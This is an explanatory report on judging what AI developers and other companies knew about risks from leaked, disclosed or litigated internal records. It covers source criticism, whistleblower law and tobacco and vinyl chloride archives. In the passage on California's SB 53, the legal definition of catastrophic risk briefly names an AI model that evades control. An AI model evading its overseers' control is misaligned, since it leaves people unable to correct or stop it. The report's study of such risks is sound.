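# Inferring what AI developers knew about risks from leaked and disclosed internal records

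## What internal records are and how they come out

Internal records are the documents and messages that people in an organisation create for one another rather than for the public, including emails, memos, chat messages, test reports, research slides and occasionally private journals. AI companies produce many of them because staff test models for dangerous behaviour before release and argue over the results in writing. When a record containing a warning becomes public, judges, journalists, regulators and historians have to work out what it shows the company knew, often from only a few pages.

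*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, says that the leading laboratories have the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks. Outsiders mostly see what those laboratories choose to publish, so they have good reason to study internal records, which were not prepared for them. But someone selected each leaked or disclosed record from a much larger set, and the person who wrote it may have had no say in the decision that readers want to judge.

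### Five meanings of "knew"

"The company knew" can mean five different claims, which this report calls levels of knowledge. Suppose a company is about to release Larkspur, an invented chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A different invented email illustrates each claim.

1. Someone recorded the risk. A tester writes to the team's shared address: "Larkspur answered 400 questions about children's doses. Nine answers were too high."
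2. Someone believed it. An engineer writes to a colleague: "I checked all nine against the handbook. They're real mistakes, and a parent could follow one."
3. Someone told a person with authority. The team lead writes to the head of product: "Before Thursday you should know that Larkspur overstates about 2% of children's doses."
4. People weighed the risk in a decision. The head of product writes to the launch group: "We talked through the dosing errors this morning. We launch on Thursday with a warning on the page, and the fix follows in June."
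5. The company said otherwise in public. The press officer writes to the head of product: "Statement went out at nine: 'Testing found no errors in Larkspur's dosing answers.'"

The tester's email proves that nine wrong answers went into a file, but the tester may not have found nine in 400 alarming, since testers write down anything odd. The engineer was alarmed but could not stop the launch. The head of product may never have opened the team lead's email, or may have read it and thought the test badly designed. The email to the launch group comes closest to showing what most people mean by knowing, but it doesn't settle whether the decision was reckless. A warning label and a June fix could be a sensible response or a disgraceful one, depending on how much too high the doses were and how many parents would ask.

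The press officer's email is damaging only when read alongside the others. Together they show that the statement was false, but it was a lie only if whoever approved it had heard about the test. A company can make a false statement when nobody above the tester knows about the errors, so proving the strongest of the five claims does not prove the rest. Some lawyers would still combine what different employees knew, under a theory called collective knowledge, which treats a company as knowing everything its employees separately know.

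### Who picks the records

In American lawsuits, records come out through discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant records that the other requests. The company's lawyers search its files and hold back what falls under privilege, the legal right to withhold confidential communications with lawyers. The plaintiff's lawyers then read the rest, which in a big case can run to millions of pages, and show the court the few most damaging records to argue that the company knew of the risk and went ahead. The company's lawyers pick exhibits that suggest it took care, so each side's filing is a selection made to support its case. Trade secrecy further limits what comes out. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that proprietary algorithms are hard to obtain through discovery and proposed whistleblowing as a counterweight.

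A whistleblower is an insider who discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to an authority, the press or the public. The whistleblower alone chooses what to copy, and only from the records they can access. They want to show that something is wrong, and serious enough to justify risking their career. The documents may be authentic and the concern sincere, but evidence the whistleblower never saw can be missing, such as a meeting where managers took the same warning seriously.

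When records are leaked to the press, more people select what the public sees. A source decides what to send, then a reporter and an editor decide what to print, which may be two sentences out of forty pages. The reporter wants a true story that people will read. The source's motive is harder to judge because readers seldom learn who the source was. That motive affects the selection, since a frightened tester would send different pages from an executive who is losing an internal fight.

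Officials can also compel a company to produce records, in the United States usually by subpoena, a binding order to hand over documents or testify. The regulator, prosecutor or legislative committee sets the subject and the dates, and the company's lawyers search for the records. Officials generally want to establish whether someone broke a rule, or to make the case for a new one, and they publish the records that support their findings. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission has been able to request information and documents from providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

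Companies release some internal material themselves, such as test results in a safety report, an account of what went wrong in an incident, or old emails that answer a critic. The company chooses what to release, and it wants to look candid or rebut an accusation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, now requires companies that develop the most computationally demanding models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. They may redact trade secrets, but they must keep the full text for five years, so a court could ask for it later.

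The same email sometimes comes out by two routes. Comparing the versions is then the quickest way to find out what somebody cut.

### Source criticism

Historians have worked with picked-over archives for far longer than journalists have worked with leaked slides. Their routine is source criticism. Martha Howell and Walter Prevenier set it out in *From Reliable Sources* (2001), a standard introduction to historical method: before relying on a document, the historian establishes where it came from, how it came into being, and whether its author was competent to report the matter and had reason to report it honestly. For an internal record this comes down to a short set of questions:

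- Who wrote it, and what could that person see?
- When did they write it, and was that before or after the decision?
- Whom did they expect to read it?
- What did they want to happen as a result?
- How did it survive, and through whose hands did it pass before it became public (its provenance)?

Small changes in the answers can reverse the meaning of the Larkspur emails. If the team lead wrote on Friday, the day after the launch, the email cannot show that anyone ignored a warning. The engineer might exaggerate to a friend but soften everything for a superior. A team lead who had spent a month asking for two more testers had a motive to make a 2% error sound grave, though the figure could still be right. Many companies delete chat messages automatically and keep email for longer, so the doubts about the test may have been in chat messages that were deleted.

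The French historian Marc Bloch argued in *The Historian's Craft* that some of the best evidence comes from witnesses in spite of themselves, people who left traces without meaning to inform later generations. Internal records get much of their authority from looking like this kind of evidence, but the resemblance is imperfect because anyone who has seen a colleague's messages in a court filing may start to write with a future reader in mind. An anxious memo can therefore be a sign of worry, of a wish to be on record as having worried, or of both.

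### Selection bias and hindsight bias

Selection bias is the error of treating the records that surfaced as typical of all those that existed. Suppose that Larkspur's makers exchanged 20,000 messages before the launch and only five became public, all of them about doses. The staff may have raised a hundred other alarms in the same urgent tone, most of them mistaken, but nobody looked for those messages because nobody sued over harms that never happened. Readers who see only the five will think the company talked of little but doses. How much the five can prove depends partly on how many warnings the staff raised in total. The bias can also favour the company, because warnings that were spoken aloud, deleted or sent to a lawyer don't surface either. A shortage of recorded warnings is therefore poor evidence that nobody was worried.

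Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a warning as clearer than it was because one knows what followed. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. He gave people an account of an 1814 war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had ended, but gave each a different ending, so some heard a false one. He then asked everyone how likely each possible ending had been. People tended to rate the ending they had heard as more likely than did those who had heard none, and they were largely unaware that it had influenced them.

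If a Larkspur user poisons a child in July, the tester's note about nine answers will look like a prediction. A fairer reader would compare it with everything else that reached the head of product that week and ask whether it would have stood out. The two errors reinforce each other because the poisoning determines both which emails people search for and how they read them.

### What the law protects in December 2026

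The law also affects which records surface, because it helps determine who dares to disclose them and to whom. In June 2024, thirteen people who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". They complained that the secrecy terms they had signed were too sweeping to let them speak openly about the dangers they saw (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Ordinary whistleblower laws, which protect reports of lawbreaking, did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of vested OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which backed down after press coverage. The letter asked companies, among other things, not to punish staff who go public with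 risk-related information after other channels have failed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It forbids developers of the largest models from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts that block such reports. It protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate, but not reports to the press. A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this definition could cover a large share of the staff or only part of a safety team. Contractors have no protection, although companies often use them to test for dangerous behaviour. An analysis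 by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists their removal among the amendments to the bill.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Wrong doses for children fit none of these categories, so a report to the attorney general would not be protected unless the Larkspur tester could point to a broken law. Without that protection, the email would be more likely to come out through a lawsuit or an anonymous leak.

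Whistleblower protection is wider when an employee reports a suspected violation of the law. California already protected any employee who reported one to the government, and SB 53 added new violations to report. One is a materially false or misleading public statement about catastrophic risk, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. An employee who has test results that contradict such a statement may therefore take both to the attorney general.

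SB 53 also creates internal records by requiring large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. At least every quarter, they must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. A report in that channel would be strong evidence that someone told a person with authority. The public may never read it, because the California Legislature exempted employees' reports from the state's public records law, and from January 2027 the attorney general will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them each year.

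In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for AI companies, and the Whistleblower Directive forbids retaliation against people who report breaches of listed EU laws. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Directive covers reports of AI Act breaches from 2 August 2026. Before then, people who used the reporting tool of the Commission's AI Office relied mainly on confidentiality. The Directive is broader than SB 53 in that it covers contractors and, under Article 15, protects some disclosures to the public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. However, it gives less protection to warnings about dangers that no rule forbids, because a report has to concern a breach.

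Two things weaken the European protection for now. The AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed part of the AI Act, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Companies therefore have fewer duties to breach. Protection also varies by country, since each member state writes the Directive into its own law. The explanatory site artificialintelligenceact.eu cites a 2024 Commission report that found shortcomings in several states, including in their measures against retaliation.

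The United States has no federal whistleblower statute written for AI staff. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to committee. The bill would protect people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not anyone has broken a law. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so the Larkspur tester would have a good claim. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) explains that the bill covers contractors and former employees, but not violations of state AI laws or staff who refuse an order they believe to be illegal. *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, by the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, lists most federal regulators and law enforcement agencies, attorneys general and Congress as permitted recipients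 of disclosures, but again not newspapers.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the bill and a Senate committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A competing draft, the Great American AI Act, would protect only employees who report violations of federal AI laws. It would also stop states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects this ban to fall hardest on laws such as SB 53. If Congress passed that draft unchanged, safety staff in California might lose their protection for warning about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

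## Tobacco: reading an archive produced by lawsuits

The tobacco industry's internal records are the biggest test of source criticism, because anyone can read tens of millions of pages of them. In 1994, whistleblowers and the US Congress released only 1,384 documents, from the British American Tobacco (BAT) group. Nearly all the rest came from lawsuits. Mississippi sued the industry in May 1994 to recover health costs, and other states followed. Minnesota refused to settle unless the public could see the documents the companies had handed over in discovery, according to the Non-Smokers' Rights Association's *Background on the Philip Morris paper trail*. A court order of 8 May 1998 set up a depository in Minneapolis, which opened with about 27 million pages. That November the companies settled with 46 other states and agreed to put copies online. A federal court later required the companies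 to keep disclosing records until 2021, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris* (2011).

Health researchers have used the tobacco industry's internal records more than any other industry's. Wieland, Rutkow and colleagues (2014), in *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research*, searched two medical databases for studies that used internal company records as data. Two people screened each of the 9,305 results, and 361 articles qualified. Of these, 325 used tobacco records and 20 used drug company records, the next largest group. The records used in 350 of the articles came from lawsuits. Only one article relied on a whistleblower's papers, which also came out later in litigation.

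About 90% of the articles examined how a company had promoted or positioned itself and its products. About 95% drew on memos, letters or documents of unspecified type, while only 20% used figures from the companies' own studies. The search left out historians' books and law journals, but what health researchers know about reading corporate records comes mostly from one industry's strategy memos and from files that opposing lawyers had requested.

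### Written and kept

Several things could have prevented a researcher in 2003 from quoting a BAT scientist's 1975 findings on nicotine. First, the scientist might never have written them down. Judge Gladys Kessler, who tried the US government's case against the industry, found that companies in the BAT group constantly urged employees not to put things in writing.

Next, the company had to keep the report, and many documents could go missing at this stage. Rolah McCabe, who had started smoking at 12, was dying of lung cancer at 51 when she sued BAT's Australian company in late 2001. BAT gave her Melbourne lawyers 844 documents, 788 of them advertisements, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom. A smoker named Cremona, who had sued the same company earlier, had obtained 11,600 documents.

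*Appendix 16.1 McCabe v British American Tobacco and its aftermath* (Liberman and Flintoff, 2019) separates what the Australian courts agreed on from what they disputed. British American Tobacco (BAT) suspended the destruction of records while any smoker's lawsuit was running in Australia. After the last of these suits ended in March 1998, BAT destroyed thousands of documents, including most of the Cremona papers, even though it expected more suits of the same kind. For the Cremona case, the defence had scanned about 30,000 documents onto discs, summarised most of them, and rated them from 1 to 5 for how much they would hurt or help in court. BAT also destroyed the database, the summaries and the ratings.

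The dispute was over why the company had destroyed the documents. Justice Geoffrey Eames ruled in March 2002 that the main purpose of its "Document Retention Policy" had been to destroy damaging records "under the cover of an apparently innocent house-keeping arrangement", as quoted by the Center for Public Integrity. He struck out BAT's defence, leaving a jury to decide only the damages, and it awarded McCabe $687,560 plus interest and costs. In The Irish Times' *Lawyers accuse tobacco giant of conspiracy*, a BAT spokesman conceded the destruction but insisted that it was legal because BAT had been unaware that anyone was about to sue. BAT may not have foreseen McCabe's own suit, which was more than three years away, but its answer is weak because it did expect suits like hers.

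Three appeal judges overturned the ruling in December 2002, after McCabe had died. They preferred an innocent explanation of the policy. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *British American Tobacco Australia Services Ltd v. Cowell* (2002), they also held that a court can punish a party for destroying records before a suit begins only if the destruction amounts to an attempt to pervert the course of justice or to contempt of court, and McCabe's side had alleged neither.

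Evidence for Eames's view emerged later. Fred Gulson, company secretary and legal counsel of BAT's Australian predecessor in 1989–90, testified in the American case that the written policy was a cover. "The whole purpose was to keep evidence out of the courts," he said. Kessler believed him. In 2006 the state of Victoria gave its courts wide powers to act when relevant records are unavailable, including drawing conclusions against a party. The litigation over McCabe's case ended in a confidential settlement in 2011.

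Judges in two countries disagreed about why the BAT group destroyed records, and Kessler had heard a witness whom the Australian judges had not. Even if she was right, the destruction shows only that someone thought the records would be dangerous in court. It doesn't show what any particular record contained, and the same problem arises when AI companies delete messages. Gulson himself said that the policy, as written, required staff to destroy scientific reports after a set time, whether the reports helped or harmed the company.

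The destruction was also incomplete. Gulson was alarmed to find reports on addiction and disease in the company's research library after colleagues had assured him they were gone. Many had come from BAT companies abroad. Companies in an international group share copies of reports, so our 1975 report might have been destroyed in Sydney but survived in England.

Philip Morris lost records even after a court ordered it to keep them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v Philip Morris*, an index to the case, records that in July 2004 Judge Kessler found eleven executives and officers "at the highest corporate level" in breach of her preservation order. She fined the company $2.75 million and barred all eleven from testifying.

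### Requested and withheld

Even if the nicotine report survived, a lawyer still had to select it. BAT kept several million documents at a depository in Guildford, England, and Minnesota's lawyers chose nearly 7,000 of them. According to *About Tobacco Industry Documents*, a web page of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the lawyers picked the documents most relevant to their trial and to Minnesota's population. The state had few Hispanic or African American residents, so they took few records about marketing to either group. A researcher who used only that set might conclude that BAT had shown little interest in those smokers.

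The lawyers marked about 380,000 pages as key for the trial as a whole, or roughly 1.4% of the 27 million. Those pages went into a database with full-text search, which made them by far the easiest to find. Researchers could therefore unintentionally keep favouring the lawyers' choices long after the case ended.

The companies' lawyers could also keep documents out of the record by claiming privilege. Gulson described how his company sent documents through a lawyer, with a note that they were "for the purpose of legal advice", so that it could withhold papers that would otherwise have had no protection. If the nicotine report had been sent that way, it would have appeared only as an entry in a list of privileged documents.

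Minnesota challenged the tobacco industry's privilege claims under the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from communications with lawyers that further a crime or fraud. A special master, a court-appointed official who handles part of a case, held hearings in July 1997 and set out findings in the Minnesota District Court's *Report of Special Master*. A committee of the US House of Representatives later published more than 39,000 documents that the industry had tried to keep from the public. Researchers can seldom check privilege claims on that scale, and with most collections they have to trust that documents were properly withheld.

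### Indexed and found

Documents were not easy to find even at the depository. Each company supplied its own index, which listed titles exactly as typed, mistakes included. Two researchers who tried the Philip Morris index reported in 2000 that a search for "cigarette" brought up 70,284 documents and "cigarettes" another 32,595. They also counted more than 125 other terms in the index that might matter to the same search, including "ciagerette", "cicaret" and "citarettes", each leading to different documents. "Memo" and "memorandum" had over thirty versions between them. An online search for every word beginning with "ciga" would still have missed more than twenty of the 125 terms.

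Some documents had no title, and researchers could find them only by the name of an author or recipient. The companies also had a private index, presumably a better one, which campaigners tried and failed to obtain.

Unlike these losses, the choices made by plaintiffs' lawyers bias the archive deliberately. Misspellings hide records without biasing the archive much, because a typist was no more likely to misspell "cigarette" in a damning memo than in a dull one. Missing titles probably introduce more bias than misspellings but less than the lawyers' choices, because scribbled notes are less likely than formal reports to have titles, and people may be franker in notes.

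Experienced researchers could partly reconstruct a document's original context from the serial numbers that lawyers stamp on each page in discovery. After finding a useful document, they looked up the pages numbered just before and after it to see what else had been in the file. They could then tell whether a nicotine report had been filed with papers for a board meeting or in a box of routine laboratory work.

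### Cited

One of the most published researchers in the field read 173 health papers from 1995 to 2004 that cited tobacco records, and coded what each reported about its purpose, sources, searching, analysis and limits. The records were the main subject of 110 papers. About 80% of those gave some account of the search, but only half described the analysis, and a third mentioned any limitations. The other 63 papers were about something else and generally cited one or two records in passing. Just over half of these made a sweeping statement about "the industry" based on a handful of records, sometimes on a single quotation. A quarter cited internal records as if they were published research.

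One person did the coding, and it captured what authors reported doing, which may be less than they did. Encouragingly, though, later papers more often combined the records with other sources, and a few began to question whether the people who wrote the records could be trusted.

A London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine handbook advises researchers to build up a body of evidence instead of hunting for one damning letter. This means finding several people, in different jobs and years, who wrote the same thing for different reasons. A scientist may exaggerate a finding to win a budget, but the lawyer and the marketing manager who plan around that finding have no stake in the budget.

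### How Judge Kessler proved knowledge

The US government assembled evidence of this kind when it sued nine manufacturers and two trade organisations in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law against organised crime. It had to prove that they had intended to deceive smokers, not just that they had been wrong. Kessler heard the case without a jury for nine months. She took live testimony from 84 witnesses and written testimony from 162, and admitted almost 14,000 exhibits. Her August 2006 ruling ran to 1,653 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc., et al* (2016), she put the number of factual findings at over 4,000.

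In *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the ruling. The examples they cited can be grouped by subject. In them, Reynolds is the manufacturer R.J. Reynolds, BATCo is a British company in the BAT group, and the Tobacco Institute was a trade organisation that the manufacturers ran.

| Subject | Inside the companies | In public |
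|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | Philip Morris's vice-president for research briefs its president, Joseph Cullman, about two years before Cullman's interview | Cullman denies on television in 1971 that cigarettes endanger pregnant women or their babies |
| Cancer | Reynolds scientists call the presence of carcinogenic compounds in cigarettes "now well established" | 28 years later, a Reynolds press release calls the link between smoking and disease "an open controversy" |
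| Addiction | Reynolds researchers write in 1991: "We are basically in the nicotine business" | Philip Morris's president says cigarettes are addictive only if Gummi Bears are |
| "Light" cigarettes | A BATCo memo of 1978 explains that smokers of weaker brands take in more tar to get their usual nicotine | The companies promote light brands as less harmful |
| Secondhand smoke | A Philip Morris scientist in 1980 finds "little to criticize" in a paper on damage to nonsmokers' airways | A Tobacco Institute booklet denies that anyone has shown a hazard |

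Cullman's row is the strongest, because a named colleague informed him and he then contradicted the information himself. Both documents in the cancer row come from one company, but the press release came 28 years after the scientists' paper, so the people who approved it may never have seen the paper. In the addiction row, the record comes from Reynolds and the denial from Philip Morris, so the pair alone doesn't show what the man who mentioned Gummi Bears knew.

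Kessler filled such gaps using testimony and the rank of the people involved. William Farone, a scientist at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified that he never met a fellow scientist there who said smoking didn't cause disease. He said executives who talked to him about the evidence discussed how the company should respond to it and didn't challenge its validity. He also described "widespread acceptance" among executives, scientists and marketing staff that nicotine was the main cause of addiction to smoking.

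Most of the people behind the false statements were chief executives, vice-presidents and heads of research. Kessler thought it "absurd" that people so senior could have been unaware of their companies' research findings. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit allowed this reasoning. For example, if company research establishes that smoking is addictive, internal memos acknowledge it, and the chief executive then tells the public that smoking is not addictive, a court may infer that the chief executive meant to deceive. A court can infer this even though the memos may never have reached the chief executive.

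The inference depends on how widely the knowledge had spread and how much it mattered to the business. Tobacco companies had studied nicotine for decades and designed cigarettes around it, so it is hard to believe that a chief executive didn't know about it. A single memo in which an employee worried about a side issue would not support the same conclusion, no matter how senior the person who later denied the problem was.

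In their *Response and Reply Brief for Defendants-Appellants*, the companies objected that Kessler had based her finding of intent on their collective knowledge. The appeal judges partly agreed, calling themselves "dubious" about a theory of collective intent, but they upheld her finding because she had also tied intent to particular executives.

### What the companies answered

Tobacco companies have often replied to quotations from the archive by calling the records old, unrepresentative or out of context.

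Many of the internal tobacco documents are old. Their age matters little when the public statement is old too, because a memo from 1969 is the right evidence for what Cullman knew in 1971. It matters more when someone uses the memo against the company's present managers. To decide whether the companies were likely to break the law again, Judge Kessler relied on newer evidence, including misleading statements they were still making at the time of the trial.

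The complaint that the records are unrepresentative is accurate. Lawyers chose 14,000 exhibits from an archive of tens of millions of pages, with the aim of winning their case. But one document can be enough to prove that somebody told Cullman something. Representativeness matters for broader claims, such as Farone's that nearly everyone at the company accepted the science. The companies had nine months in court to answer that claim, and they knew their own files better than anyone. A company that has destroyed records is also badly placed to complain that the rest are misleading. The complaint is stronger against the health papers that generalize from one quotation to a whole industry.

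Context can change what a record proves. William Kloepfer, the Tobacco Institute's vice-president for public relations, wrote to its president that the industry's position was "subject to the charge, and may be subject to a finding" that it was making false or misleading statements. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit treated this as an admission, but a prudent publicist might write the same thing about a legal risk whether or not the charge was true. The letter proves that Kloepfer warned the institute's president, but a reader would need the rest of the letter and the surrounding papers to judge what Kloepfer believed about smoking.

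The companies had a better argument about secondhand smoke. Kessler herself found no scientific consensus on its dangers before the Surgeon General's 1986 report, and the companies could point to some scientists who still had doubts after that. The appeal judges replied that the companies' own research had shown hazards since the 1970s. But appeal judges let a trial judge's finding stand if the evidence permits it, even when they would have decided otherwise. The evidence that executives lied about secondhand smoke is therefore weaker than the evidence on lung cancer, though the appeal judges upheld both findings.

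The companies also argued that the public already knew smoking was dangerous, and in many lawsuits they hired historians to say so. The appeal judges replied that the law requires only that a reasonable buyer would think the subject important, not that the buyer would have believed the companies' denial.

R.J. Reynolds (2010) went further when it asked the Supreme Court to take the case, saying there was no finding that any individual had said anything they believed to be false. That claim is hard to reconcile with the appeal judges' use of Cullman's interview as an example of a company representative knowingly telling an untruth. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*, the Supreme Court declined to hear appeals from either side in June 2010. This left the 2009 judgment in place without a ruling on R.J. Reynolds's argument.

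The government also accused the companies of deliberately refusing to use or sell workable designs for less hazardous cigarettes. Kessler found that the same exhibits and witnesses did not prove this.

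## Vinyl chloride: historians dispute what company papers prove

Vinyl chloride is a gas used to make PVC, one of the most common plastics. In January 1974 the chemical company B.F. Goodrich announced that workers at its PVC plant in Louisville had developed angiosarcoma, a very rare liver cancer. The historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner argued in *Deceit and Denial* (2002) that chemical companies had already learned by early 1973 that low doses of the gas caused cancer in animals. According to the book, the companies agreed to keep the results confidential and withheld them from US health officials.

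The companies, which were facing lawsuits from sick workers, hired another historian to attack the book. Judge Kessler heard both sides before she drew conclusions from the tobacco papers, but most people who want to know what is in a company's files have to rely on the summary of an expert who is often paid by one side's lawyers.

Markowitz and Rosner got access to the company papers through a lawsuit. Billy Baggett Jr., a Louisiana lawyer, had sued thirty companies and their trade association on behalf of a worker's widow and obtained hundreds of thousands of documents in discovery. According to The Nation's *Cancer, Chemicals and History*, the companies had apparently hoped to overwhelm him with paper. A larger law firm then asked the two historians whether the files contained anything useful. Rosner and Markowitz (2009) recalled in *The Trials and Tribulations of Two Historians* that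 they turned the files into a 300-page timeline, which became the basis for further lawsuits.

### What the companies wrote

Some of the evidence was never secret. Duck (1975), in *Vinyl chloride carcinogenesis*, dates the first published animal results to 1971, when the Italian researcher Viola reported tumours in rats. The rats had breathed air containing 30,000 parts per million (ppm) of vinyl chloride, far more than any worker would normally breathe.

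The confidential results came from experiments that a group of European companies had commissioned from another Italian, Cesare Maltoni. According to the Environmental Working Group, an American campaign organisation, the industry knew by November 1972 that Maltoni had found a rare liver cancer in animals at 250 ppm. That was half the average exposure that the industry's trade group, the Manufacturing Chemists Association, had been recommending as acceptable for workers. Maltoni published the results in 1974.

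PBS's *The Program*, a web page for a documentary that used the historians' research, prints extracts from the papers. These carry most of the argument:

- **October 1972.** In a pledge to the European sponsors, the recipients promise to hold the results "strictly in confidence within our company" until the sponsors consent to release.
- **5 February 1973.** An Ethyl Corporation memo reports a meeting: "All agreed the results certainly indicate a positive carcinogenic effect" at or above 250 ppm.
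- **26 March 1973.** A letter to an executive at Conoco mentions a "moral obligation not to withhold from the Government" significant information.
- **21 May 1973.** A trade association paper advises: "We should not volunteer reference to the European project." If anyone asked directly, the companies could not deny knowing about it.
- **19 July 1973.** Two days after the companies met federal officials, a Union Carbide memo reports that the "chances of precipitous action by NIOSH on vinyl chloride were materially lessened". NIOSH, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, is the federal agency that studies dangers at work.

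Companies routinely promise to keep each other's unfinished research confidential. This promise is harder to defend because the March letter shows that someone had noticed it conflicted with a duty to inform the government.

### Scranton's charges

Philip Scranton, a business historian at Rutgers University, wrote his 41-page critique for a case in Jackson, Mississippi. A former chemical worker with liver cancer was suing Airco and others, and Markowitz was a key witness for him. Rosner and Markowitz say the critique was meant to disqualify Markowitz from testifying. Scranton declined to discuss it with The Nation, which sided firmly with Rosner and Markowitz.

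In History News Network's *The Chemical Industry's Attack on Historians*, Markowitz and Rosner listed the six headings under which Scranton accused them of breaching professional guidelines, including "Misrepresentation and Omission", "Inadequate Documentation" and "Professional Ethics". On ethics, Scranton complained that Markowitz had "subverted" confidential refereeing by suggesting reviewers for the manuscript and knowing who they were. The Nation answered that university presses commonly ask authors for names. This book had eight reviewers instead of the usual two or three, and they spent two days going through it with the authors. Roy Rosenzweig, a vice president of the American Historical Association, saw no violation of its standards.

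That answer resolves the ethical complaint, but a well-reviewed book can still misread its sources. University presses don't expect reviewers to check footnotes. According to The Nation, lawyers for PBS and HBO did check them, because both broadcasters made films from the research. But a broadcaster's lawyer mainly wants to know whether the company could win a libel suit, and avoiding libel is a lower standard than being fair.

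The authors answered the charge of poor documentation by pointing to 81 pages of notes. The number of notes doesn't show whether the quotations are fair, but the authors also promised to post the documents online. *The Deadly Politics of Industrial Pollution* (2005), a blog post about their website, shows that they also published Scranton's critique there, beside their response.

Scranton also accused Markowitz and Rosner of quoting selectively and of one-sided advocacy. They replied that the companies' idea of objectivity would force a historian to give self-serving statements equal weight and to report every conflicting detail, however trivial. Historians do have to leave things out, but whether Markowitz and Rosner left out too much depends on the document.

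### Checking the papers

Scranton objected to the phrase "the industry", arguing that only individual companies existed. The authors answered that those companies had formed an association that claimed to speak for the industry. Wheeler (1973), a Union Carbide employee, supports them in *Manufacturing Chemists Association Vinyl Chloride Research Projects*, where he used "industry" the same way in reporting on the association's May meeting. But he also named seven sponsoring companies, including Monsanto and Exxon, that had no representative there, and described disagreements among those that did. His memo is good evidence of what the people at the meeting knew, but a jury deciding whether Airco was liable would need evidence about Airco specifically.

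The title of the book's main chapter on vinyl chloride, "Evidence of an Illegal Conspiracy by Industry", comes from the same memo. In it, Wheeler listed points that people had made about the need for a presentation to NIOSH. The first was that the association's letter of 26 March "could be construed as evidence of an illegal conspiracy by industry" if the companies did not publish the information or at least give it to the government. The chapter title omits "could be construed" and the "if". The full sentence, which the courts' completeness rule would require, is an argument for disclosure. The association had apparently acknowledged in the letter a moral obligation to tell the government, so staying silent afterwards would look like a conspiracy.

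PBS prints the sentence with an ellipsis before the "if", although no words are missing there. The Nation calls the letter a legal memo about concealing the link with cancer, but the extract that PBS prints urges disclosure. The full sentence is still damaging, because it shows that people at the meeting thought continued secrecy might look criminal. Wheeler also recorded an awkward remark that, if the European results were not going to be available, the companies should have gone to NIOSH a year earlier.

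The most important dispute is over what NIOSH learned at a meeting on 17 July 1973. Best (1973), the trade association's secretary-treasurer, sent the sponsoring companies confidential notes of the meeting, titled *Vinyl Chloride Research Program*. In them, he wrote that David Duffield, who represented a British chemical company and spoke for the European sponsors, told the officials that the new rat tests had produced some tumours. When an official asked about doses, Duffield said 250 ppm was the lowest level at which tumours had appeared. If Best's notes are accurate, *The Nation* was wrong to write that the companies failed to disclose the low-dose results to federal agencies.

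NIOSH's director, Marcus Key, gave a different account of the meeting. The Environmental Working Group quotes his August 1974 testimony to the US Senate that nobody had mentioned liver cancer or named the new Italian investigator. Best's notes are consistent with his testimony on both points. The accounts conflict over whether NIOSH heard the 250 ppm figure. PBS prints a record of a May 1974 conversation in which V.K. Rowe of Dow Chemical, who had attended the meeting, said after checking his notes that NIOSH had heard it. According to the same record, the notes and recollections of NIOSH staff did not confirm this.

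Best's version is probably right about the figure. He finished his notes within three days, six months before Goodrich's announcement gave anyone a reason to argue about the meeting, and he sent them to people who had been there. He did have a motive to record a disclosure. Rosner told PBS that the companies never expected anyone to see their documents, but Wheeler's memo shows that some of their staff were already thinking about how the March letter would look as evidence. Most likely, Duffield mentioned 250 ppm briefly and the officials missed its importance. Key said that NIOSH would have acted quite differently if it had heard about liver cancer. He may have been right, but he said so after the workers' cancers had become public.

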